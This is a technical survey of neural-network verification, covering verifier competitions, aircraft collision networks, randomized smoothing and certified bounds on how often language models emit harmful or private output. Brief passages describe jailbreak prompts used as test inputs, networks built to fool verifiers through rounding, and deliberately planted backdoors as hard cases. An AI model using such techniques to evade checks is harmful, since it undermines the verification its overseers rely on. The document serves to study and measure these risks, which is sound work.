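The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this procedure with two refinements to the bounds, one for each Greek letter in its name. Some steps need a line below the ReLU as well as one above it, and any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 will do. The tool uses gradients to find the $\alpha$ values that give the tightest final bound. The $\beta$ values use the conditions that splitting adds, such as $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0$. For $\beta > 0$, adding $\beta(x_1+x_2)$ to $y$ cannot lower it within that branch, so an upper bound on the total is also an upper bound on $y$. Outside the branch, the added term is negative, which stops points there from inflating the bound.

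A verifier can also split the input region instead of the ReLUs. If it cuts the toy region at $r = 0.7$ into slices in which $x_2$ varies by $w$, interval arithmetic gives a bound of $1.4 + w$ for each slice, so 14 slices of width 0.1 complete the proof. With ten inputs that each needed 14 slices, the verifier would have to check about 290 billion boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research centre CEA-List, therefore splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks.

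### Why the exact problem is hard

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of PyRAT that distinguishes two properties of a verifier. A verifier is *sound* if its proofs and bounds are never wrong, and *complete* if it can always determine whether the constraint holds, given enough time. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. For the toy network at $r = 0.5$, it gives a bound of 2 when the true maximum is 1, and running it for longer doesn't tighten the bound. Branch and bound on the ReLUs is both sound and complete, but it may take impractically long.

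In 2017 Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a constraint is NP-complete. This means a yes answer is easy to check. Given the right choice of active and inactive ReLUs, the network is linear, and standard methods quickly find a violating input. It also means the problem is at least as hard as every other problem whose yes answers are easy to check, and no known method solves all of these quickly.

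The second part follows from turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". With 1 for true and 0 for false, $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ is 1 if the choice breaks that condition and 0 otherwise, so adding up these terms over all conditions counts the broken ones. Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, but for each input $x$, $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ is zero only at 0 and 1, so a second output can flag any other value. If the constraint forbids both outputs from being zero at once, finding a violation means solving the puzzle.

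This concerns the worst case. Networks trained for ordinary tasks may be much easier to verify than networks that encode puzzles. However, the undetectable backdoors in the previous section show that someone can also create hard cases on purpose.

### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues verified networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and its developers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, which describe the distance, direction and speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system follows the advice with the lowest score.

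Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. Property 1 requires the clear-of-conflict score to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Property 3 forbids clear-of-conflict advice when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Property 7 forbids strong turns when the aircraft are far apart vertically.

The Reluplex program extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs these inconsistencies one at a time, and considers a ReLU's two cases separately only when repeated repairs fail. It proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. It proved properties 3 and 4 for all 42 networks tested, found violations of property 2 in most networks, and timed out on property 7.

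These networks are still a standard benchmark. It has 186 problems, because properties 1 to 4 are each tested on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47. Vibecheck, one of the three, took about three minutes in total to prove property 1 for all 45 networks. All three tools found a counterexample to property 7 in under 2 seconds. Faster hardware explains only part of the improvement since 2017.

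A network that satisfied all ten properties could still cause a collision, because the properties cover only certain kinds of encounter and only one piece of advice at a time.

### What the 2026 competition solved

The competition's main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a constraint on a stated region of inputs, and a time limit. The organisers ran all 13 tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and running out of time scored zero. They rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100, for a maximum total of 2,400. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that came ninth.

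| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 93.8% | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,279 | 92.1% | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,814 | 79.4% | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 78.2% | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665 | 46.0% | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025. Vibecheck was new, and its team built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

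SuperSimple runs a PGD attack and then computes relaxed bounds without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so branch and bound seems to matter mostly for proofs.

The winner solved 93.8% of the problems, but that figure depends on the mix. Nearly a third of the problems involve small text classifiers with 30 inputs, and the winner solved all of those. It solved 90.9% of the rest.

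The number of parameters (the weights and similar constants inside the network) is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

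VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved compliance on all 18 of its problems. Some of these problems let only one pixel change, which leaves most of the network's internal values nearly fixed. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they multiply changing quantities together and use functions that straight lines bound less tightly. The vision transformer benchmark also excludes problems that a basic method could prove and those where an attack found a violation, so the 61.5% is a score on problems selected for difficulty.

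Another benchmark uses image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed it, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks before choosing the benchmark's 60 problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One network labelled 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the tool proved that the label stays correct when every pixel can change by up to 2/255 of its range. It ran out of time on 6.6%, so the true share lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. A wider version of the network labelled 85.4% correctly, but the proven share fell to 60.3% and the timeouts rose to 14.3%. A network trained for pixel changes of up to 8/255 labelled 57.2% of unaltered images correctly and was provably robust to such changes on 35.5%. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 selected problems.

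### Soundness in practice

A sound algorithm can still give wrong answers if its implementation has bugs. NeuralSAT's 94 penalties came from the text classifiers and from SoundnessBench, a benchmark whose designers hid counterexamples that ordinary attacks would probably miss. The winner's one penalty also came from SoundnessBench. The rules also penalise claiming a violation without a valid counterexample, so not every penalty means a false proof. Agate collected 955 penalties, partly because a late bug spoiled its counterexamples.

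The organisers usually don't know the right answer. They detect a false proof only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample, and no tool did so for the vision transformers. A tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 of those problems, while the winner reported 123. ACT may have found a better method, but a program that always answered "proved" would have had the same score, and ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The vision transformer benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose tools that report false proofs. Tools must already supply counterexamples that a separate program can check, and Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require the same of proofs.

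One entrant, SobolBox, is not claimed to be sound. It samples inputs and uses optimisation to look for extreme outputs. If even the most extreme outputs it finds are within the limit, it reports that the network complies, although failing to find a violation doesn't prove there are none. The organisers counted 204 of these answers as correct, and SobolBox received two penalties.

### Proofs about numbers that computers don't use

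Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but the program that runs the network rounds after every operation. In the usual 32-bit format, adding 0.9 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Imagine a network that computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 16{,}777{,}216) - 16{,}777{,}216$$

for $x$ between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic the output equals $x$, so a verifier can correctly prove that the output is above 0.5 whenever $x$ is. The program outputs 0 every time. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) exploited rounding in a similar way in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, to build networks that a complete verifier wrongly declared robust.

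Ordinary networks don't contain such extreme numbers, so rounding matters mainly when an output is very close to the limit. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that slightly violated the problem's constraints. But as Ladner and colleagues point out, loosening the constraints creates a different problem, which may have a violation when the original has none. One tool's proof and another's counterexample could then both be correct. Under the 2026 rules, a near-miss counterexample earns points but can't overturn a proof, which doesn't fully remove the conflict. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 problems in the competition's second track, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each got credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one problem must have counted as both proved and violated, probably because of a near-miss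 counterexample.

A verifier can allow for rounding by widening every bound slightly, which PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. A user can also leave a margin, for example by proving that $y \le 1.49$ when the requirement is $y \le 1.5$, but this works only if the rounding errors add up to less than 0.01.

### Counting every violation

Verification normally gives a yes-or-no answer, but a similar procedure can give the violation rate for inputs spread evenly over a region. Marzari and colleagues compute bounds on the network's output for the region. If every output within those bounds violates the constraint, they add the region's volume to the violating total. If none does, they discard the region. Otherwise, they split it and repeat the process on each part.

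On the toy network, this quickly finds the strip where $x_1 > 0.75$, but it never finishes with the two triangles, because their slanted edges always pass through some boxes, which then contain both violations and compliant inputs. If the squares start with side 0.25, each halving of the side doubles the number of undecided squares and halves their total area. After ten halvings, 2,048 squares remain undecided, covering 0.003% of the inputs. In practice, "exact" counting therefore stops at some smallest box size. With five inputs, each halving multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 16 instead of 2.

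Counting violations is also harder in principle than verification. Verification can stop at the first violation it finds, but a count has to cover the whole region. Counting is *#P-complete*, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions to a 3-SAT formula.

Marzari and colleagues counted violations of property 2 in three ACAS Xu networks, using linear relaxation and a graphics processor to handle many input boxes at once. An approximate method gave lower bounds on the count with more than 99% confidence.

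| Network | Violation rate | Time for the full count | Lower bound | Time for the lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 1.28% | 45 min |
| 4.9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0.10% | 59 min |
| 5.8 | 2.2% | 4 h 35 min | 1.76% | 51 min |

An older method without these improvements had not finished any of the counts after 24 hours. For comparison, α,β-CROWN needed about 0.3 seconds to find one violation in each of these networks in the 2026 competition.

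Random testing would be a much better way to get these figures. At a rate of 0.15%, a million random inputs would contain about 1,500 violations, which gives the rate to within about 3% of its value and probably takes seconds for networks this small. Counting is worth the hours it takes only if someone needs to locate every violating region, or if the rate is too low to measure by sampling. The approximate method's lower bounds are less useful for a safety argument, which needs an upper bound on the rate. Counting was used only on networks with at most 13 inputs and 300 ReLUs.

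### Proofs about probabilities

Berrada and colleagues prove bounds for networks that are themselves random, and for inputs whose distribution is only partly known. For example, sensor noise might follow any distribution as long as the noise never exceeds a certain size. If the true distribution is among those the proof covers, the proof avoids some of the problems caused by unrepresentative tests.

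Their method can be shown on a single random number $X$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the task is to find an upper bound on the average of $e^{-X}$. The crudest bound is 1, the value at $X = 0$. For any number $\theta$, adding and subtracting $\theta X$ gives a family of other bounds:

$$E[e^{-X}] = E[e^{-X} - \theta X] + \theta E[X] \le \max_{0 \le x \le 1}\,(e^{-x} - \theta x) + \theta E[X]$$

In their worked example, $X$ follows a normal distribution with centre 1 and standard deviation 1, cut off below 0 and above 1. Its average is 0.54. The best choice of $\theta$ is −0.632, which gives a bound of 0.66, and the true value is 0.61. (The paper reports a bound of 0.37, which can't be right because it is below the true value. It uses 1 as the average of $X$ and so ignores the cut-off. The general theorem doesn't depend on this example.)

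Berrada and colleagues replace the straight line $\theta x$ with any function $\lambda(x)$ and apply the same step to each layer. Every choice of functions gives a valid upper bound, and in many cases some choice gives the exact answer, as $\lambda(x) = e^{-x}$ does in the example. But for a large network, the best functions are as hard to work with as the original problem, so practical verifiers use simpler ones, which give a looser bound.

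They tested this method on networks that had not been trained to be easy to verify. For a handwritten-digit classifier with random weights, the share of images with provably correct labels under small changes rose from 60.2% with earlier methods to 74.6%. The results were weaker for a network that had to be less confident about unfamiliar pictures than about familiar ones. The proven minimum probability that it ranks a random pair of familiar and unfamiliar pictures correctly, under small changes to the unfamiliar picture, rose from 0% to 29%. This is a large improvement, but guessing achieves 50%, so the result doesn't prove that the network can tell the two kinds apart.

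### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* gives robustness guarantees for much larger image classifiers because it uses only the network's outputs. It runs the classifier on many copies of the image, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel value, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the classifier answers "cat" on a share $p$ of noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. Then $p$ and $\sigma$ determine how far an attacker can move the image before "cat" might lose its majority.

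Let the attacker move the image by a straight-line distance $d$ in some direction. The noisy copies move with it, so the probability of landing among the "cat" images changes. The worst case is the arrangement of "cat" images that loses the most probability. Moving the image reduces the probability of the points behind it and increases that of the points ahead, and the ratio depends only on how far along the direction of movement a point lies. In the worst case, then, all the "cat" images lie on the near side of a flat boundary. To contain a share $p$ of the original noisy copies, the boundary must be at a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ ahead of the original image, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. After the move, the boundary is closer by $d$, and the share of "cat" answers is still at least

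$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For $p = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, $R = 0.5 \times 2.326 \approx 1.16$. No attack within that distance can change the answer.

The formula is exact, but testers have to estimate $p$ from noisy copies. They use a lower Clopper–Pearson bound, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If the network labels all 1,000 copies "cat", $p$ is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.23. With 100,000 copies, all labelled "cat", the radius is still only 1.91. To reach 3 with the same $\sigma$, the network would have to label about 7 billion copies "cat" without exception. More noise would increase the radius for a given $p$, but it would also make the pictures harder to recognise.

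The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so running the underlying network once per image to save time provides no guarantee. Even the smoothed classifier normally estimates its majority answer from a limited number of copies of the image.

Straight-line distance also combines the changes to all pixels, so the same change per pixel produces a larger distance in a larger image. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 moves it by 0.22. The same change to an image with 150,528 values, the size VGG-16 takes, moves it by 1.52, which is beyond a radius of 1.16.

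In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) guaranteed the right answer within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove most of the noise from each noisy copy of an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The two models together have more than 800 million parameters, several times as many as the largest network in the verification competition.

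### Proofs beyond a single image

Many of these results concern one image and tiny changes to it. A proof that noise can't change a classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog" on one picture doesn't cover the next picture, and robustness to noise is a small part of what people want from a classifier. Testers can address the first limitation by trying to verify a random sample of images. The share proven in the sample estimates the share that the tool could prove among all images from the same source. If the tool proves 66.0% of 10,000 sampled images, it could prove at least about 65% of new images, with 95% confidence.

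Small control systems offer a better answer, because there a proof can cover every state of the system and a run of any length. The benchmark cersyve uses a *safety certificate*, a second network $h$ that assigns a number to each state. The verifier has to prove two things about all states within fixed limits:

- Every state with $h \le 0$ is safe.
- If $h \le 0$ now, then $h \le 0$ after the controller's next action.

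A system that starts with $h \le 0$ then stays safe at every later step, so checking single steps proves safety for runs of unlimited length. The benchmark combines the certificate, the controller and the equations of motion into one network that ordinary verifiers can handle. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each solved all 12 problems, six with proofs and six with counterexamples.

Another benchmark tests a controller for a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers. The extra function measures how far the aircraft is from its target state, and the verifier must show that this function's value keeps decreasing. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 80 problems, proving the property in 68 of them. No other tool proved it in any, so this kind of property is still difficult to prove even for a network with only six inputs.

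These proofs depend on the equations of motion. In the quadrotor benchmark, a small network replaces the real physics, and the proof does not account for any difference between the two. The cersyve systems have at most six state variables, far fewer than the thousands of numbers in a camera image.

One way to include a camera is to replace it with a network that generates images. A benchmark for steering an aircraft along a taxiway connects such a generator to the controller. The combined network's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 of the benchmark's problems, nearly all with proofs that the steering command stays close to a simpler linear formula. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the stated limits, but a real camera may capture something the generator never produces,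 such as a puddle or a worn line.

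## What can be proved about a large language model?

Four numbers determine each picture in the taxiway benchmark, but the prompts a chatbot can receive have no such short description. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{103}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens. A verifier could cover them only in large groups, and its bounds would have to stay tight across each group. α,β-CROWN had difficulty verifying vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, and even a small chatbot has billions.

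Besides the model's size, another obstacle is that a proof needs the constraint as a formula, and nobody has a formula for "harmful". Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Lumos*, add that companies don't publish the weights of their best models, and that with so many possible inputs some failures are inevitable, so a claim that the model meets the constraint on every input would be false.

Proofs that cover every possible text exist for tiny models. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) present an algorithm that can prove that a given string "overwhelms" a model, meaning that the output stays the same no matter what text follows the string, up to a stated length. They tested it on a single-layer transformer.

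For large models, researchers fix one prompt and prove limits on its elicitation probability.

### The tree of possible answers

Because a language model writes one token at a time, the possible answers to a prompt form a tree. The root is the empty answer, and each branch adds a token with the probability the model gives it. A path ends at an end marker or a length limit, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. Grading every answer and adding up the probabilities of those that violate the constraint would give the exact elicitation probability, but there are more than $10^{165}$ possible answers of 32 tokens.

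Exploring part of the tree is enough to give limits. Suppose the explored branches hold 90% of the probability in compliant answers and 3% in violations. The other 7% could all comply or all violate the constraint, so the elicitation probability is between 3% and 10%. In general, if $C$ is the probability found compliant and $V$ the probability found violating, then

$$V \le p(x) \le 1 - C$$

These limits have no confidence level because they involve no random sampling, but they do depend on the grader's accuracy. If the grader wrongly passed answers with a combined probability of 2%, the correct limits would be 5% and 12%.

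*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a toy model that is asked to list some files and responds with a computer command. A command violates the constraint if it contains `rm` (which deletes files), `chmod` (which changes permissions) or the location of the password file.

| Complete answer graded | Probability | Verdict | Limits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0–100% |
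| `ls -la` | 30% | Compliant | 0–70% |
| `ls` | 18% | Compliant | 0–52% |
| `echo ~` | 10% | Compliant | 0–42% |
| `rm -rf /home` | 9% | Violation | 9–42% |

### Violations that later words can't undo

The toy model begins its answer with `rm` 12% of the time and with `chmod` 5% of the time. It cannot remove those words later, so the software could count both beginnings as violations immediately. That would raise the lower limit from 9% to 17% and avoid three runs of the model.

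This shortcut is valid only if an answer that breaks the rule partway through still breaks it when complete, whatever the model writes next. Bans on specific content meet this condition, because an email address stays in the answer once written. Many rules about the whole answer do not. If an answer must include a disclaimer, it breaks the rule until the disclaimer appears, and if it must be a working program, the first half usually won't run. An answer may also quote a fraudulent email and then explain how to recognise it. For such rules, the shortcut would count some compliant answers as violations, so the supposed lower limit could be above the true probability.

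Nazeri and colleagues require this condition. The latest version of BEAVER doesn't, because it can wait until an answer is complete before grading it, so it works with any grader that always gives the same verdict on the same text. It still uses the shortcut to save time on two of its three tasks. In the toxicity task, the condition holds by definition, since an answer counts as toxic if any beginning of it scores at least 0.5 on an automatic classifier. In the programming task, Wadhwa and colleagues assume it holds.

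### The most probable answers first

BEAVER always picks the most probable unresolved part of the tree. If that is an unfinished answer, one run of the model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If it is a complete answer, the grader classifies it. The search stops when everything unresolved has a probability of at most a tolerance $\epsilon$, or when the budget runs out.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that if each run extends one unfinished answer, no other order reaches a given tolerance $\epsilon$ in fewer runs. Any such method has to extend every unfinished answer whose probability is above $\epsilon$, and BEAVER extends only those. The probabilities of unfinished answers of the same length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can each exceed 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001 and answers of up to 32 tokens, the search therefore takes fewer than 32,000 runs, however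 large the vocabulary is.

A search order that reaches a tolerance quickly may not reach a decision as quickly. On one programming test, two other search orders used 30% to 40% more runs than BEAVER's but proved 65 and 73 prompts safe, compared with 54 for BEAVER.

The experiments covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Each task had 300 prompts, each consisting of random jailbreak instructions (text meant to overcome a model's refusals) followed by an ordinary test request. In the privacy task, an answer of up to 16 tokens was a violation if it contained any of 3,294 email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron. In the programming task, the model continued C or C++ code for up to 32 tokens, and a rule-based detector checked the code for insecure patterns. In the toxicity task, the model finished a sentence in up to 32 tokens.

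The table gives limits on the elicitation probability, averaged over the prompts. A prompt counts as risky if its lower limit is above 10%, and as safe if its upper limit is at most 10%.

| Model | Privacy | Toxicity | Toxicity prompts: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3–48.7% | 9.2–31.6% | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 46.4–47.3% | 68.3–96.9% | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.7–53.0% | 60.6–99.6% | 262 / 0 / 38 |
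| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 51.4–53.4% | 21.4–43.4% | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47.7–49.0% | 76.3–97.8% | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The privacy limits are tight because a few addresses account for most of the probability, and the search needed only 15 to 26 runs per prompt. The toxicity limits are much wider. On the programming task, between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts remained undecided, depending on the model. Each prompt took about two minutes on the two harder tasks.

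Even the tight limits apply only to behaviour as the grader's rule classifies it. The privacy prompts list five people with their email addresses at one provider, then ask for a sixth person's address. A model that correctly guesses the address from the person's name counts as leaking it, even if it never memorised the archive.

Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. But that sampling method is also designed to give certain bounds, which it computes by adding up the probabilities of the distinct answers it draws. Ordinary sampling with a Clopper–Pearson bound is a much stronger baseline. If 29 random answers are all clean, the elicitation probability is below 10% with 95% confidence, and 29 answers of 32 tokens take at most 928 runs. BEAVER used 1,139 runs per prompt on the programming task and still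 left many prompts undecided, although its results have no sampling error.

The proof also applies only to the probabilities that the software read from the model. These varied slightly between runs, probably because of rounding, so a prompt very close to the 10% threshold could change category. The limits hold for sampling at temperature 1, so a provider that uses another temperature needs a new search.

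### Searching with a guide that may be wrong

If violations are extremely rare, a search that starts with the most probable answers may use all its compute on refusals, so Nazeri and colleagues direct the search towards harmful answers. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from a model without restrictions, and compute the tested model's average internal activity on each set. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a direction, and the search favours unfinished answers that are fairly probable and whose activity points in that direction. It considers only the 10 or 20 most probable tokens at each step. When the grader finds a violation, the search adds the probability of that unfinished answer to the lower limit.

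The guide affects only which beginnings the search tries. Each probability in the total comes from the tested model, and the grader has marked each of the counted beginnings as a violation. With a useless guide, the search would find few violations, so the lower limit would be small but still valid, whereas an importance-sampling estimate that misses some violations is wrong.

The tests used Phi-4 and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and answers of up to 128 tokens. The table compares the search with random sampling at a temperature of 1. Each method could generate up to 1,000 tokens and chose from ten tokens at each step.

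| Model | Request | Guided search: at least | Clopper–Pearson, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Ingredients of an explosive | 2.3 in 100 trillion | 0–26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ingredients of an explosive | 4.3 in 10 million | 0–5.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Tools for hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 7.9 in 10 billion | 0–9.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ways to rob a bank | 1.8 in 100 million | 0–10% |

Phi-4's upper bound is so high because a thousand tokens is enough for only about a dozen random answers. For Llama's answers about the explosive, the two methods together place the probability of a violation between 4.3 in 10 million and 5.2%, a range that spans a factor of about 120,000. Showing that the probability is above zero adds little, because a model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every possible text some probability. The examples of violations may be more useful. Some of Phi-4's began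 with the odd token "IAA", which the model rarely generates but which led to harmful answers.

In three of these tests, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three forbidden names. In the Wi-Fi test, one such answer warned that hacking is illegal and then named a common network tool. The limit on how often the model writes a forbidden name is certain, but a stricter definition of harm would give a lower limit.

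Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own implementation of the guided search on 50 prompts per task, counting a prompt as risky if its elicitation probability was above 10%. With budgets matched to BEAVER's, the search proved 12 and 13 programming prompts risky for two models, compared with BEAVER's 19 and 18. On toxicity it proved 6 and 20, compared with BEAVER's 8 and 47. Looking at the most probable answers first should work well at a 10% threshold, so these results don't show which method is better at a threshold of one in a million.

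### Why upper limits are harder

Once the beginning of an answer breaks the rule, the grader can count every continuation as a violation without checking it. An answer that has complied so far may still break the rule in its next sentence, so the grader has to check it to the end. To prove that the probability of a violation is at most one in a million, the grader therefore has to pass complete answers that together hold 99.9999% of the probability.

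Listing enough answers to cover most of the probability becomes infeasible as answers get longer. Suppose each token in a typical answer has a probability of 0.8. A 32-token answer then has a probability of about 0.08%, and about 1,100 such answers cover 90% of the total probability. With 128 tokens, covering 90% takes about 2 trillion answers.

Refusals show the problem clearly because a model can phrase them in countless ways. Wadhwa and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They sampled the reasoning and applied BEAVER to the answer that followed. On the toxicity task, 301 of the reasoning texts from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking contained a decision to refuse. BEAVER proved the answer risky after nine of them and safe after one. The other 291 cases stayed undecided because each phrasing of the refusal was too improbable for the search to reach.

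Searching longer reduces the unresolved probability only slowly. For Qwen3-4B on the programming task, lowering the tolerance from 1% to 0.1% and then to 0.01% raised the average number of runs from 219 to 1,161 and then 6,126. The unresolved probability fell from 39% to 25% and then 15%. If that trend continued, reducing it to 0.1% would take over 200 billion runs per prompt. With random sampling, 3,000 answers without a violation, which take at most 96,000 runs, give an upper bound of 0.1% on the probability of a violation, with 95% confidence. Accepting a small chance of error therefore saves a great deal of computation when a model nearly always complies.

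BEAVER's usual settings also restrict how low the upper limit can go. To save memory, it discards improbable tokens and counts their probability as unresolved. The discarded probability averaged 2.4% on the programming task, so BEAVER would have to discard less to prove a limit well below that.

### Certificates over many prompts

A limit proved for one prompt doesn't apply to other prompts. Lumos is a programming language for making claims about a whole distribution of prompts. The tester writes a program that specifies how to build a random prompt, how to grade the answer, how many times to repeat this, and what confidence is required. The program builds prompts from a graph, a set of items with links between them. In one example, the items are harmful questions and the links join related ones. Each run picks a random path through three questions, asks them in one conversation, and counts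 as a success only if all three answers are safe. The software then uses the number of successes to compute a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the probability of success.

Chaudhary and colleagues also used Lumos to test models that answer questions about pictures. The program chose the weather and whether to put a barrier on the road, and a driving simulator drew the scene. Each interval is for the probability of a correct answer and is based on 200 scenes.

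| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

Grading is easy here because the program controls whether there is a barrier. But the correct answer to the right-turn question is always yes, so a model that answers yes to everything would score 100%. The paper calls Qwen2-VL's result in the rain a critical safety failure, although in its example the model advised against the turn because of poor visibility, which is more cautious than dangerous. Llava's failures to stop seem more serious. In one, it described the road as clear when there was a barrier ahead.

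A Lumos certificate is statistical because the program tests a random sample of prompts, and it would remain so even if the tester could prove every individual verdict. It covers only the prompt distribution that the tester wrote. The formula applies only if the tools and grader stay the same between runs and carry no information from one run to the next.

Proofs and sampling can be combined. Chaudhary and colleagues ran BEAVER on 50 random prompts for each of ten privacy tests and averaged the proven limits. They then widened the averages with the empirical Bernstein inequality, which works for any numbers between 0 and 1. In its usual form, the margin is

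$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance in the sample and $\delta$ the permitted error. For Qwen3-4B, the average limits on the probability of revealing a private address were 24% and 48%, and for Llama-3.2-3B they were 10% and 61%. The small number of prompts contributes a good deal to this width. With $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.025$, the second term alone is 21 percentage points.

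When the researchers instead sampled one answer per prompt with the models' default settings, the interval was only 1% to 6% for both models. They attribute the difference to those settings, which make unlikely answers rarer. The sampled figure is therefore more relevant to people who use the default settings, and the proven one to anyone worried that people will change an open-weight model's settings.

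Wadhwa and colleagues count risky prompts instead of averaging limits. From 300 prompts per task, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the privacy prompts in their distribution are risky for every model. The count gives no comparable upper limit, because undecided prompts might be risky too. For Qwen3-4B on the programming task, 103 prompts were risky and 143 undecided, so the share of risky prompts in the sample could be anywhere from 34% to 82%.

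### Proofs from an understood mechanism

Earlier work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks, tried to shorten proofs by first working out how a model does its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The constraint is exact, so the proof doesn't depend on a grader's judgement.

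Running a model on all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, and takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. The models use a simple method that hardly depends on the order of the numbers. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy the number that gets the most.

A proof that uses part of this explanation checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and derives results for the rest. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations, 4 million times fewer than checking every sequence, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. If inputs are uniformly random and every wrong answer is a violation, this proves that the violation rate is at most 4.7%. The true rate is 0.08%. A proof that relies more on the explanation takes about $2^{21}$ operations, but proves an accuracy of only at least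 70.2%.

The bound gets worse because the explanation is incomplete. A proof has to assume that every unexplained part of the model has the worst possible effect on the output. In practice these effects may be small and mostly cancel out, but their worst cases add up across components. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle to using the method on larger models.

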